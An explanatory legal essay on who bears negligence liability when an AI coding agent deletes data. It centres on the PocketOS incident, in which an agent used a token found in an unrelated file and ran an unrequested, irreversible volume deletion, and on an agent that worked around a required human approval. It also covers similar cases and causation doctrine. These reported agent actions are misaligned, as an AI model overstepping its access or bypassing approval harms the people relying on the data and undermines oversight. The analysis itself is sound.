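# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent's Error Meets Missing Safeguards

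## AI agents, safeguards and what negligence law asks

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and carry them out with tools, such as by running commands or calling another company's software. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and do office tasks, and some of that work requires access to systems that hold valuable data. When an agent damages such a system, the injured party may seek compensation under negligence law, which requires people and companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

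Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its software and the agent deletes the company's live database, as a coding agent did at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Nobody asked for the deletion, but the agent had access rights that let it delete anything, no person had to confirm the action, and the same command could destroy the only backup. One ordinary safeguard (anything that prevents an action or limits its damage) would have stopped the deletion or made it harmless. Several companies could have supplied one, which raises the question of how to divide the loss among them.

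### The companies in the chain

Lawyers and engineers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies the features that matter for liability: the system plans, chooses between courses of action and changes things in the world, with little human involvement between the instruction and the result. A language model does the planning, and the tools are usually ordinary code that executes whatever command the model selects. So if the model picks the wrong command, a tool can delete a database without malfunctioning.

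*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses "autonomy" in a similarly modest sense, to mean that developers and deployers do not fully determine the system's behaviour in advance. A vending machine dispenses a drink because a programmer wrote a rule linking the coin and the button to the drink, but no such rule led from the software fault to the deletion.

Four companies were involved in the deletion. The developer trained the model. The agent provider sold a product built on the model. The infrastructure provider, such as a cloud host, runs the systems on which the agent acts. The deployer put the agent to work and set its access. The loss also involves the people it affects. IMDA divides these roles further, with separate entries for companies that supply tools and companies that supply platforms for building agents, and it notes that one organisation can hold several roles. A developer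 that sells its own coding agent is also the agent provider.

Each company controls only some of the safeguards. The developer selects training data, tests the model for safety and can train it to follow instructions, but it knows little about how a particular business will set up the agent. The agent provider chooses the tools and can build in an approval step. The deployer decides what the agent may read, write or delete. The infrastructure provider designs the interface that receives commands, including how much access each key allows. IMDA's list of errors by companies that supply such interfaces includes authorisations that break the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

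These areas of control overlap. The host could have required confirmation before a deletion, the agent provider could have done the same inside its product, and the deployer could have withheld the powerful key. The lack of a confirmation step therefore does not alone identify who should have provided one.

A written rule is not always a safeguard either. An approval step protects a database only if the agent cannot bypass it. IMDA's working group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug at a company where the head of engineering had to approve every change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the requirement and published the fix.

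### Active failures and latent conditions

Safety researchers were studying accidents of this kind in nuclear plants, railways and ferries in the 1980s. The best-known account is psychologist James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by a front-line operator such as a pilot or train driver. A latent failure is a decision, most likely by a designer, manager or maintenance worker, whose harmful effects stay hidden until a local event triggers them. Reason wrote that disasters involving both have many causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew's oversight was the active failure, and the latent failures included undermanning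 and strong pressure from management to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

Reason later replaced "latent failure" with "latent condition", a change that Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace to the nuclear engineer John Wreathall. The new term allows for decisions that leave a weakness in a system without being errors. This matters for the law because a latent condition need not result from anyone's negligence.

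*Human error* (Reason, 2000) explained the Swiss cheese picture of accidents to doctors and brought it to a wide audience. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes that open, shut and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. In the database case, the slices are the AI model's training, the limits on access, the confirmation step and the separate backup. The wrong command made a hole in one slice, and most of the others were missing.

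Reason was writing about people's slips and lapses, but his scheme also fits an AI agent because the agent occupies the operator's position, whatever one thinks of its psychology. He observed that the specific form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, whereas people can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong. The same applies here, since anyone with access to the settings could have checked what the agent's key permitted, even though hardly anyone could have predicted which command it would run.

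Layers also matter because of simple arithmetic, as Hopkins (2023) explains in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. If barriers are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. Three barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million. With only one of them in place, the same hazard gets through one time in a hundred. Hopkins argues that major accidents happen mostly because barriers that should have been there were missing, and seldom because of a one-in-a-million coincidence. Barriers that share a weakness give much less protection than the multiplication suggests. For example, a backup that the agent's own key can delete adds very little protection against misuse of that key.

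Among the model's critics, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson reads it as a row of dominoes, with each failure toppling the next. Hopkins answers this well by pointing out that, in Reason's picture, when one barrier fails, the next normally stops the failure from going further. Each barrier failure is a but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, but none is enough to cause the harm alone.

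A more troubling objection is that the model lets an investigator trace any accident to management. Some manager could nearly always have done more, so an investigator who keeps looking will nearly always find a latent condition. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a 2004 complaint by Young and colleagues that investigations can become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when plain human error was the main factor. Reason himself had already warned in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" in the search for contributions remote in time and place from the accident.

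The objection also weakens some of the statistics behind the model. Reason cited an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes. He reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them. But the count depends on what the analysts chose to call a root cause and on how far back they looked.

Hopkins concedes that every accident has infinitely many but-for causes. An injured worker, for example, would have escaped injury by staying at home that day. He therefore concentrates on causes that somebody could have controlled. This seems right for preventing the next accident but is too loose a test for assigning liability. The deployer could have kept one separate backup, or two, or a third in another country, and its control over the number does not show that stopping at any particular point was careless. Hopkins himself recognizes that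 hindsight helps an investigator draft recommendations but can distort a negligence case, because after the event it is easy to conclude that a reasonable person would have acted otherwise.

### The questions of a negligence claim

A court has to look beyond the finding that an AI agent issued the wrong command, where an accident investigator may stop, because the agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. IMDA treats this as settled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce started from the same premise in its draft statement on AI harms. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that issues non-binding statements of English law. Although agency law defines an agent as a person with authority to act for another, an AI agent is software that someone has chosen to use.

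If an investigator puts half the blame on the agent, a court must assign that half to a person or company, or to no one. The agent's error does not by itself prove that the developer was careless, since a carefully trained model can still make mistakes. If every company in the chain took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. IMDA's working group regarded such cases as a serious unsolved problem. The database case is easier to resolve, because ordinary precautions were missing and a court can ask who should have taken them.

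It does so through a sequence of questions, each of which can end or reduce the claim.

1. Duty: did this defendant owe this claimant a duty to take reasonable care? In Singapore, for example, courts consider whether damage was foreseeable, how close the relationship was, and whether policy reasons, including the contracts between the parties, count against a duty.
2. Breach: did the defendant fall below the standard of a reasonable company in its position? This is where the court separates a careless omission from a latent condition that was nobody's fault.
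3. Factual cause: would the loss have happened anyway, had the defendant taken care?
4. Scope of liability: is this loss among those for which the wrong makes the defendant answerable? A later act or event may have contributed so heavily that it ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability.
5. Damage: what loss has the claimant proved, and is it of a kind that negligence law compensates?
6. Division: if more than one party is at fault, possibly including the claimant, how much does each bear?

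Courts do not always follow this order. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), Lords Hodge and Sales of the UK Supreme Court first asked whether the harm was actionable, and they considered the scope of the duty before breach. Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence* explains that they were not creating new tests. The judges' last question covers three reasons for refusing compensation for part of a loss: it was too remote, it had a different effective cause, or the claimant could reasonably have avoided it. In the same lawsuit, a customer can therefore call a missing backup the deployer's breach, while a developer can call it the real cause of the loss or argue that the deployer should have avoided the loss.

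The unpredictability of agents seems most likely to upset this scheme on the question of foreseeability. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the Taskforce concluded in its final statement that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Courts in common law countries generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, regardless of exactly how it came about. Losing data is a familiar risk of giving any program the power to delete, even if an agent does it through a strange chain of commands. Some members of IMDA's group went further and argued that, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, those who build and use them have foreseen that risk too. That argument goes too far if it makes every conceivable harm foreseeable, and it isn't needed for a deleted database, where the type of harm is already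 foreseeable.

Lawyers who have examined the matter mostly think that negligence law's existing tests can handle these cases. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce found English law largely capable of handling AI harm without a special regime. Herbosch argues for targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul. The reservations within IMDA's group were mainly about proof. A claimant may need the developer's proprietary code, the agent's records and expensive experts just to show which company's conduct caused the harm.

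### Three claimants

The answers also depend on who is suing. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle, and so has some control over the risk, with a hospital patient who has no control because they do not know that AI is involved in the treatment. When a database is deleted, some claimants are in a position like the driver's, some are in one like the patient's, and one group is in between.

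The deployer may sue its suppliers. It chose the agent and set its access, so its own omissions count against it and may reduce what it recovers. It also has contracts with at least some of those suppliers, which may exclude or cap its claim. IMDA's group expected parties with stronger bargaining power to use such terms to disclaim liability for many incidents.

The deployer's customers chose the deployer but took no part in configuring the agent. They can rely on their own contract with the deployer, and the missing backup strengthens their case. They usually have no contract with the developer or the host. Under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it, so a customer cannot rely on a promise about backups that the host made to the deployer. A customer without a contract would have to sue the developer or host in negligence, and courts are often reluctant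 to compensate purely financial loss in such claims.

Strangers have no contract with anyone in the chain. One example is a traveller whose booking was in the deleted records and who dealt only with one of the deployer's customers. Even though the traveller did nothing careless to contribute to the loss, the claim may fail because a court finds that no duty of care was owed. IMDA's group doubted whether an agent provider is close enough to such people to owe them a duty, since a duty to everyone an agent's actions might affect would be almost a duty to the whole world. One answer is that companies that release agents for use at scale should have those people in mind, though the group accepted that such a duty would still need limits.

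## The PocketOS deletion and three comparable cases

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car hire firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In the April 2026 deletion, PocketOS was the deployer, the rental firms were its customers, and the strangers were the drivers who came to collect cars and found that the firms had no record of them. PocketOS was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, was the infrastructure provider.

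Most of the known facts come from two parties with an interest in the outcome. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion, when his data was still missing. Railway replied three days later with a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on which command did the damage and how the agent was able to run it, but they disagree about access rights and backups, which matter most for liability.

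### From a test environment to the live data

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes away from customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details did not fit the system it was trying to use. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data.

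To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host instructions. The command contained the token, an instruction called volumeDelete and the ID of a volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data, the live records the rental firms were using. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too.

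A task in staging reached production because the delete command named no environment. Railway's guide for programmers, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The command applied to the volume, so an agent that assumed it would affect only staging could have destroyed live data. This fits the agent's written explanation to Crane that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging and had not checked.

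Crane called this explanation a confession, but it is weak evidence. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, makes the same point and recommends relying on session logs. The confession also cites a rule that the deletion did not break. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command. According to ServiceNow, however, Crane's own project rules did prohibit destructive commands that the user had not requested.

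Crane showed ServiceNow those rules, the file containing the token and the session log, so his account no longer depends only on his word. ServiceNow is not neutral, though, because it sells controls for AI agents. Its conclusion that the model "didn't fail" is hard to accept when the model guessed wrong about a destructive command.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. In a post on Saturday the 25th, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives the 24th. Some reports imply the 25th, including ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), which calls Sunday the day after the incident. It appears to date the deletion from Crane's post.

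### The outage and the recovery

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers could work again, but without the reservations and sign-ups from those months. Crane spent Saturday helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and he expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Crane is the only source for these effects on customers.

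Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane about the recovery dated the next day, 27 April, a gap that a difference in time zones could explain. Cooper and Crane both say the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when the two men got in touch. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days, counting from the deletion.

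The 30 hours that Computing and others report as the length of the outage ran from the deletion to when Crane wrote his post. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, but he does not say when the service came back. A claimant would need to know when it did, because a firm with no system loses more per hour than a firm with an outdated one.

Railway could restore the data because it kept what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, in case hardware or a whole data centre failed. He says the deletion also spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. A recent separate copy therefore existed, but PocketOS could neither see nor restore it without Railway's help. Only Railway has described how these copies work, though Crane confirms he got his data back.

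### Who controlled each safeguard

In *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, the lawyer Jason Priebe (2026) lists four safeguards that were missing in the case: narrow access rights, confirmation before deletion, separate backups and human approval of irreversible actions. His one important mistake is calling the deletion command "unauthenticated". Railway's system accepted the command because it carried a valid token. The weakness was how much a valid token allowed its holder to do.

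The table below divides Priebe's safeguards more finely and adds the model's own behaviour.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What PocketOS's founder said | What the supplier said |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token with narrow rights | Railway designed the types of token; PocketOS created this one | Railway gave no warning of the token's powers, and every token could do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the right choice obvious |
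| Keeping the token where the agent could not find it | PocketOS | He would not have stored it had he known its powers | The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine |
| Confirmation before deletion | Railway | Its absence is "indefensible in 2026" | The API runs any authenticated command, and customers' automated scripts rely on that |
| A delay in which to undo a deletion | Railway | Nothing stood between a valid request and total loss | The dashboard had a 48-hour delay and this older route did not; Railway has since added it |
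| Human approval inside the agent | Cursor built the feature; PocketOS could choose settings | Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and it failed | No public statement from Cursor by the time of the recovery |
| A model that stops and asks | Anthropic trained the model; Cursor and PocketOS wrote instructions for it | He was using the best model available and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post | No public statement from Anthropic by the time of the recovery |
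| A separate backup | Railway decided where to store its backups; PocketOS could keep its own copy elsewhere | A copy on the same volume is not a backup | Railway kept copies at another site, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |

Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other less about the token than they seem to. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the widest access available. But those restrictions only limit where a token works, and do not let a customer create one that can read data but cannot delete it. As late as August 2026, the accepted answer to dimau in the Railway support forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had no read-only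 tokens.

So Crane was wrong that customers could not limit a token to an environment, but right that they could not limit it to a kind of task. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data. But if Crane needed the token to manage domains for his live services, even a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. In that case, PocketOS's choice of token made less difference than Railway's account suggests.

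It is unclear whether human approval failed or was never switched on, and the answer could shift blame between Cursor and PocketOS. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane does not say that Plan Mode was on in April, or which approval settings he used. Priebe assumes the configuration did not require approval and suspects that whoever set it up was overconfident, but he offers no evidence about the settings.

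Crane documents written instructions to the model, some from Cursor and some his own. He correctly came to regard these as advice that could not enforce anything. This counts against him as well as Cursor, because PocketOS was relying on the same kind of instruction.

### The same mistake on 13 April

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same command, volumeDelete. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explained on the support forum that two volumes had been attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and that they had mistakenly deleted the one holding the live data. A Railway employee replied that volumeDelete removes a volume immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, and the API "bypasses this safeguard". The thread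 does not record any recovery of the data.

The post is written in the first person and mentions no AI agent, although a tool could still have helped. It appears to describe a person who, while trying to fix a fault, chose the wrong volume and lost everything at once. PocketOS's agent made much the same error. In Reason's terms, the two cases shared a latent condition, although a person committed the active failure in one and a program did in the other. Railway's chief executive later described the PocketOS case as the work of a "rogue customer AI", but the deletion route was dangerous for careful people too.

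For a negligence claim, the 13 April post is evidence of notice, meaning that the defendant knew or should have known of a danger in time to act. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025), published in August, is earlier evidence. It announced the 48-hour period for deleted volumes and explained that customers needed it because they might be moving too fast or might have "selected the wrong environment". Railway had thus identified this kind of mistake and built a remedy for it eight months before PocketOS lost its data, but had left the API without that remedy.

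Railway has a fair reason for not adding a confirmation step. Automated scripts routinely delete volumes through the API, and developers expect those commands to take effect when sent, so a confirmation prompt could break the scripts. This is a much weaker reason for not adding a delay, which lets the script finish and keeps the data for two days. Railway added the delay within days of the PocketOS deletion.

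PocketOS also had notice of some of these dangers. Railway's API guide stated in mid-April that the delete instruction would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway's page on backups had included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" since at least February. Crane calls that fact "buried", and it was one short line near the end of the page. But a company that keeps its customers' bookings on a host can reasonably be expected to read the host's page about backups.

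Months earlier, another customer, tlonny, had written in the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about regularly wiping test volumes and fearing an accidental wipe of the production one. A second forum member suggested a ready-made template for keeping a backup off Railway's systems. Anyone at Railway who read the thread could have seen the danger, and a customer could already have used the template to protect itself.

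The warnings covered the backups and the permanence of deletion, but not the fact that a token made for managing domains could delete a database. Crane complained that he did not know this, and Railway has conceded that its design steered customers towards the wrong token.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, so that an "overeager agent" could not wipe out data in one step. Railway also delayed deletion of the backups. In August, a reply in the Railway forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* described the 48-hour period as in force. The other weaknesses in the table changed less. Railway still had no read-only tokens that month, and it was telling its Postgres users that volume backups do not protect against deletion of the volume itself.

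Priebe argues that the new delay "tells you everything you need to know" about where the safeguard belonged, but in US federal courts a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because the rule-makers did not want to discourage repairs. The claimant may use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Railway could hardly dispute it, because its dashboard had used the same delay since August 2025. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements were already in development before the deletion. He offered this as a sign of diligence, but it also suggests that Railway had noticed the gap.

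### Who took the blame in three other cases

Crane blamed Cursor and, more heavily, Railway, whose failures he called "arguably worse" because they were built into the system. Computing reports that many people who replied to him on X blamed PocketOS for letting an agent near critical data. Three other incidents also involved an agent with broad access and a destructive action, but the blame fell elsewhere each time.

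The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which disrupted a service for about 13 hours. Amazon publicly rejected this explanation and attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that only one service in one region was affected, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

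Amazon's reply treats one latent condition, excessive access, as the whole cause. That access explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, since it sells Kiro to other companies. The choice of explanation makes little difference between Amazon and an injured customer, because Amazon was the agent provider, the infrastructure provider and the deployer. If those had been three companies, as in the PocketOS case, "user error" would have been an argument for making the deployer pay.

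In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly wiped the finished Swedish season of the reality show *The Challenge* weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and months of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" in its own account of the loss. That phrase could refer to the person who gave the agent access, the person who should have been supervising it or whoever was responsible for a second copy. A court would have to separate these omissions, which were possibly made by different companies.

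Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online data-science community DataTalks.Club, blamed himself when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the site's course platform, including two and a half years of students' submissions. He described the incident in a post published in March 2026. He had been using the agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written record of what exists. The agent worked from an old record that included the live platform, and it ran the command that removes everything listed. The command deleted the database and its automated backups. About a day later AWS, which hosted the platform, restored the data from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his AWS account.

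He said the agent had earlier advised him to keep the new project separate from the existing platform, and that he had overruled it to save a little money. He concluded that he had relied on the agent too much and should have reviewed destructive commands himself. He later added deletion protection and backups outside Terraform's control.

As at PocketOS, the ordinary backups were deleted along with the database, and the host found a copy that the customer could not access. Yet Crane held his suppliers responsible, while Grigorev blamed himself. This is partly because Grigorev had knowingly given the agent a tool for removing infrastructure, whereas Crane says he did not know what his token could do. But Grigorev was writing about what he could have done differently, and his account leaves open whether AWS or Anthropic should also have done more.

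## Whether a missing safeguard caused the harm

Crane blamed his suppliers for PocketOS's loss, and Grigorev blamed himself for his own loss. A court would ask, more narrowly, whether the loss would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken care. Even if a claimant has shown that each company in the chain owed a duty and was careless about the safeguard it controlled, the claim fails against any company whose care would have made no difference.

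US lawyers usually take the but-for test from section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm, under which conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct" (as reproduced by Open Casebook). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, writes the Restatements as summaries of US law, and courts often adopt them. English courts start from the same test. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it generally flexible enough for AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

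### One safeguard at a time

Robertson (2009) divides the test into four steps. The court identifies the injury, identifies the allegedly negligent conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to be careful while everything else stays the same, and asks whether the claimant would then probably have escaped the injury.

Railway's failure to delay deletions sent through its API is a but-for cause of the harm. In the corrected history, the agent sends the same command, but Railway holds the volume for 48 hours. Crane would almost certainly have cancelled the deletion in that time, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the real one.

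The lack of a separate backup was also a cause of the harm. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy outside Railway's systems, the agent would still have deleted the volume, but PocketOS could have restored nearly everything. It restored a three-month-old copy that weekend, so it evidently knew how to restore from a backup.

The agent's error also passes the but-for test, because the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask. The error and the missing backups were therefore both causes of the loss, and neither is a reason to doubt the other. Every accident has countless but-for causes, so the law focuses on those that somebody was at fault for creating.

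For that reason, proving that the agent's error caused the loss does not prove that Anthropic's negligence did. A claimant would have to say what was careless about the model's training and then show that a carefully trained model would probably not have made this guess. The legal scholar Leon Green wanted to drop that requirement. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) explains that Green would have asked only whether some aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the harm, and would have used duty to limit liability. Under that test, a claimant could prove causation against a developer whenever its model sent the command. Most courts have rightly rejected Green's view, because it would remove the link between what the developer did wrong and what the claimant lost.

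Whether PocketOS's carelessness with the token caused the harm depends on what a careful company in its position would have done. The carelessness was a but-for cause if that company would have limited the token to staging, but not if it would have limited the token to production. The claim that Railway should have offered tokens that could only manage domains looks stronger, but only if Crane would have chosen one.

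### Safeguards that work alone and safeguards that work together

Either the delay or the backup alone could have saved PocketOS's data. Other safeguards are useless on their own. An alert, for instance, helps only if somebody is there to act on it.

Suppose a host keeps deleted data for one hour and should alert the customer immediately, and the customer should have someone on duty to respond. The host sends no alert, and nobody is on duty. The table compares this case with the case of the delay and the backup. Each starts with both safeguards missing, and the table shows the effect of adding one at a time.

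| Change to the history | A delay and a separate backup | An alert and a person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None: both missing | Data lost | Data lost |
| Add only the first | Data saved | Data lost |
| Add only the second | Data saved | Data lost |
| Add both | Data saved | Data saved |

Adding either the delay or the backup would have changed the outcome, so the absence of each is a but-for cause. Adding only the alert would have changed nothing because nobody would have seen it, and adding only the person wouldn't have helped without an alert to see. The absence of the alert is therefore not a but-for cause, and neither is the absence of the person, although the data would have survived if both companies had done their jobs.

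This result is perverse because each party's carelessness gives the other a defence. If the customer had kept someone on duty, the host's failure to send an alert would have been a but-for cause of the loss. A rental firm whose bookings were in the database could sue both and lose both cases, although it would have won against either one if the other had been careful.

Like the alert, a confirmation prompt works only if it reaches a person who reads it. If Railway had required a second command to confirm a deletion, the agent could have sent that too, because it held the token.

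The easier pattern appears in a 2025 case involving automation, in which a Florida jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to pick up his phone, and Tesla's design let him override the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to other legal scholars, Wright (2025) considers both failures but-for causes. An attentive driver could have stopped the car if he had enough time, and so could automatic braking that he could not override. Wright considers Tesla's failure to make drivers watch the road a but-for cause only if this driver, had he been watching, would have seen the danger and braked in time.

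### The car with the doubtful brakes

The best-known example of two safeguards that work only together comes from *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), an Alabama Supreme Court decision. The company rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit a woman named Adams with it. She sued the company for renting out a car with defective brakes. The court held that a rental company owes people on the street a duty to inspect its cars with reasonable care.

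Witnesses disagreed about whether the brakes were defective, and some evidence suggested that Green had driven fast over a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The trial judge had refused the company's request to give the jury two instructions that fitted this version of events. The Supreme Court held that both instructions stated the law correctly and sent the case back.

Scholars have since simplified the case into a puzzle in which the brakes certainly did not work and the driver certainly never pressed them. David Fischer describes the court as deciding that puzzle in the rental company's favour. Wright objects that the court never found the brakes defective, and admits that he misdescribed the case too. His new description, that there was insufficient evidence of a defect, also goes a little too far. The court thought the evidence did not favour Adams, but it reversed because the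 trial court had refused the requested instructions, and it left the facts to another jury.

The puzzle remains whatever the court decided. The company can argue that working brakes would have made no difference because the driver never pressed them, and the driver can argue that pressing them would not have helped because they were faulty.

Wright's general solution is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which builds on earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition was a cause of the harm if it belonged to a set of actual facts that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the condition.

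The test works well when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned without it. But the first fire, the dry weather and the wooden house form a sufficient set without the second fire, and removing the first fire makes that set insufficient. The first fire is therefore a cause, and so is the second by the same reasoning.

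In the brakes puzzle, the same method at first gives the same answer, that both failures would count as causes. A moving car and a pedestrian in its path are enough for an injury when combined with either a driver who does not brake or brakes that do not work. Wright resists this answer because he thinks only one of the failures actually prevented the braking, but he has changed his mind about which one.

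The philosopher Enno Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* traces how Wright's view changed. In 2011, Wright argued that braking is a process that starts with pressing the pedal. Because the driver never pressed it, the defect in the brakes had no effect, and the driver alone was the cause. By 2022, he argued instead that the brakes were the cause, because they had failed before the driver did. In his 2025 message, Wright writes that "you cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

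Neither version of Wright's argument works well for the host and its customer. Suppose the customer stopped keeping anyone on duty in January, the host's alerts broke in March, and the agent deleted the data in April. A rescue would have begun with an alert, so under Wright's 2011 argument the host is the only cause. Under his later argument the customer is the only cause, because a rescue had been impossible since January, when nobody was left on duty. If the alerts had broken the previous December instead, the later argument would make the host the only cause. Yet the dates don't affect how careless either company was or what either could have prevented in April. Wright could answer that both omissions could have been fixed until the deletion and so took effect together, but the rental company could also have repaired its brakes at any time before the drive.

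Enno Fischer tests the 2011 argument with the example of a ball flying towards a window. A fielder catches the ball, but a solid brick wall stands between him and the window. It is odd to say that the fielder saved the window, because it was never in danger. It is similarly odd to say that the driver alone caused the harm by not pressing brakes that could not have worked.

Fischer writes the case as equations. The brakes operate only if the company repairs them and the driver applies them, and the pedestrian is hit if they do not operate. Swapping the company and the driver leaves the equations unchanged, so any definition of cause based only on this structure must treat the two alike. Anyone who blames only one of them needs a further fact that distinguishes them. For example, the driver may have been able to prevent the accident without the brakes by swerving. Or he may not have tried to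 brake because he had just learned that the brakes were faulty.

This approach is more useful to a court than Wright's search for the first interruption, because the parties can use it to work out what evidence to look for. In the alert case, if a person on duty could have noticed the missing data without an alert, that person is like the driver who could have swerved, and the customer's failure to have someone on duty is a but-for cause. If the customer stopped keeping someone on duty because the host's alerts had been unreliable for months, the two omissions are not independent, since the customer might have kept someone on duty if the alerts had worked.

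David Fischer argues that courts have to decide such cases on policy grounds, much as they decide how far liability should extend. He thinks it is often best to ask the jury whether each omission was a "substantial factor" in the harm. He is right that courts can't avoid a policy choice. Both companies in the alert case can prove every fact they rely on, and the court must still decide whether a careless company may use another's carelessness as a defence. But his proposed question gives a jury little help in making that choice, and he concedes that courts have never meaningfully defined "substantial factor".

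### Rules for harm with more than enough causes

The Restatement (Third) has since dropped the substantial-factor test. This change persuaded the highest court in Massachusetts to adopt the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes (Garmisa, 2021). Section 27 of the Restatement makes an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

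The exception was written for cases like the merging fires, on which courts once disagreed. In an 1898 Wisconsin case, the wrongdoer escaped liability because the other fire had an innocent origin. In *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case, the railway that set one of the fires was liable regardless of how the other started. Section 27 follows *Anderson*, according to Sebok (2024).

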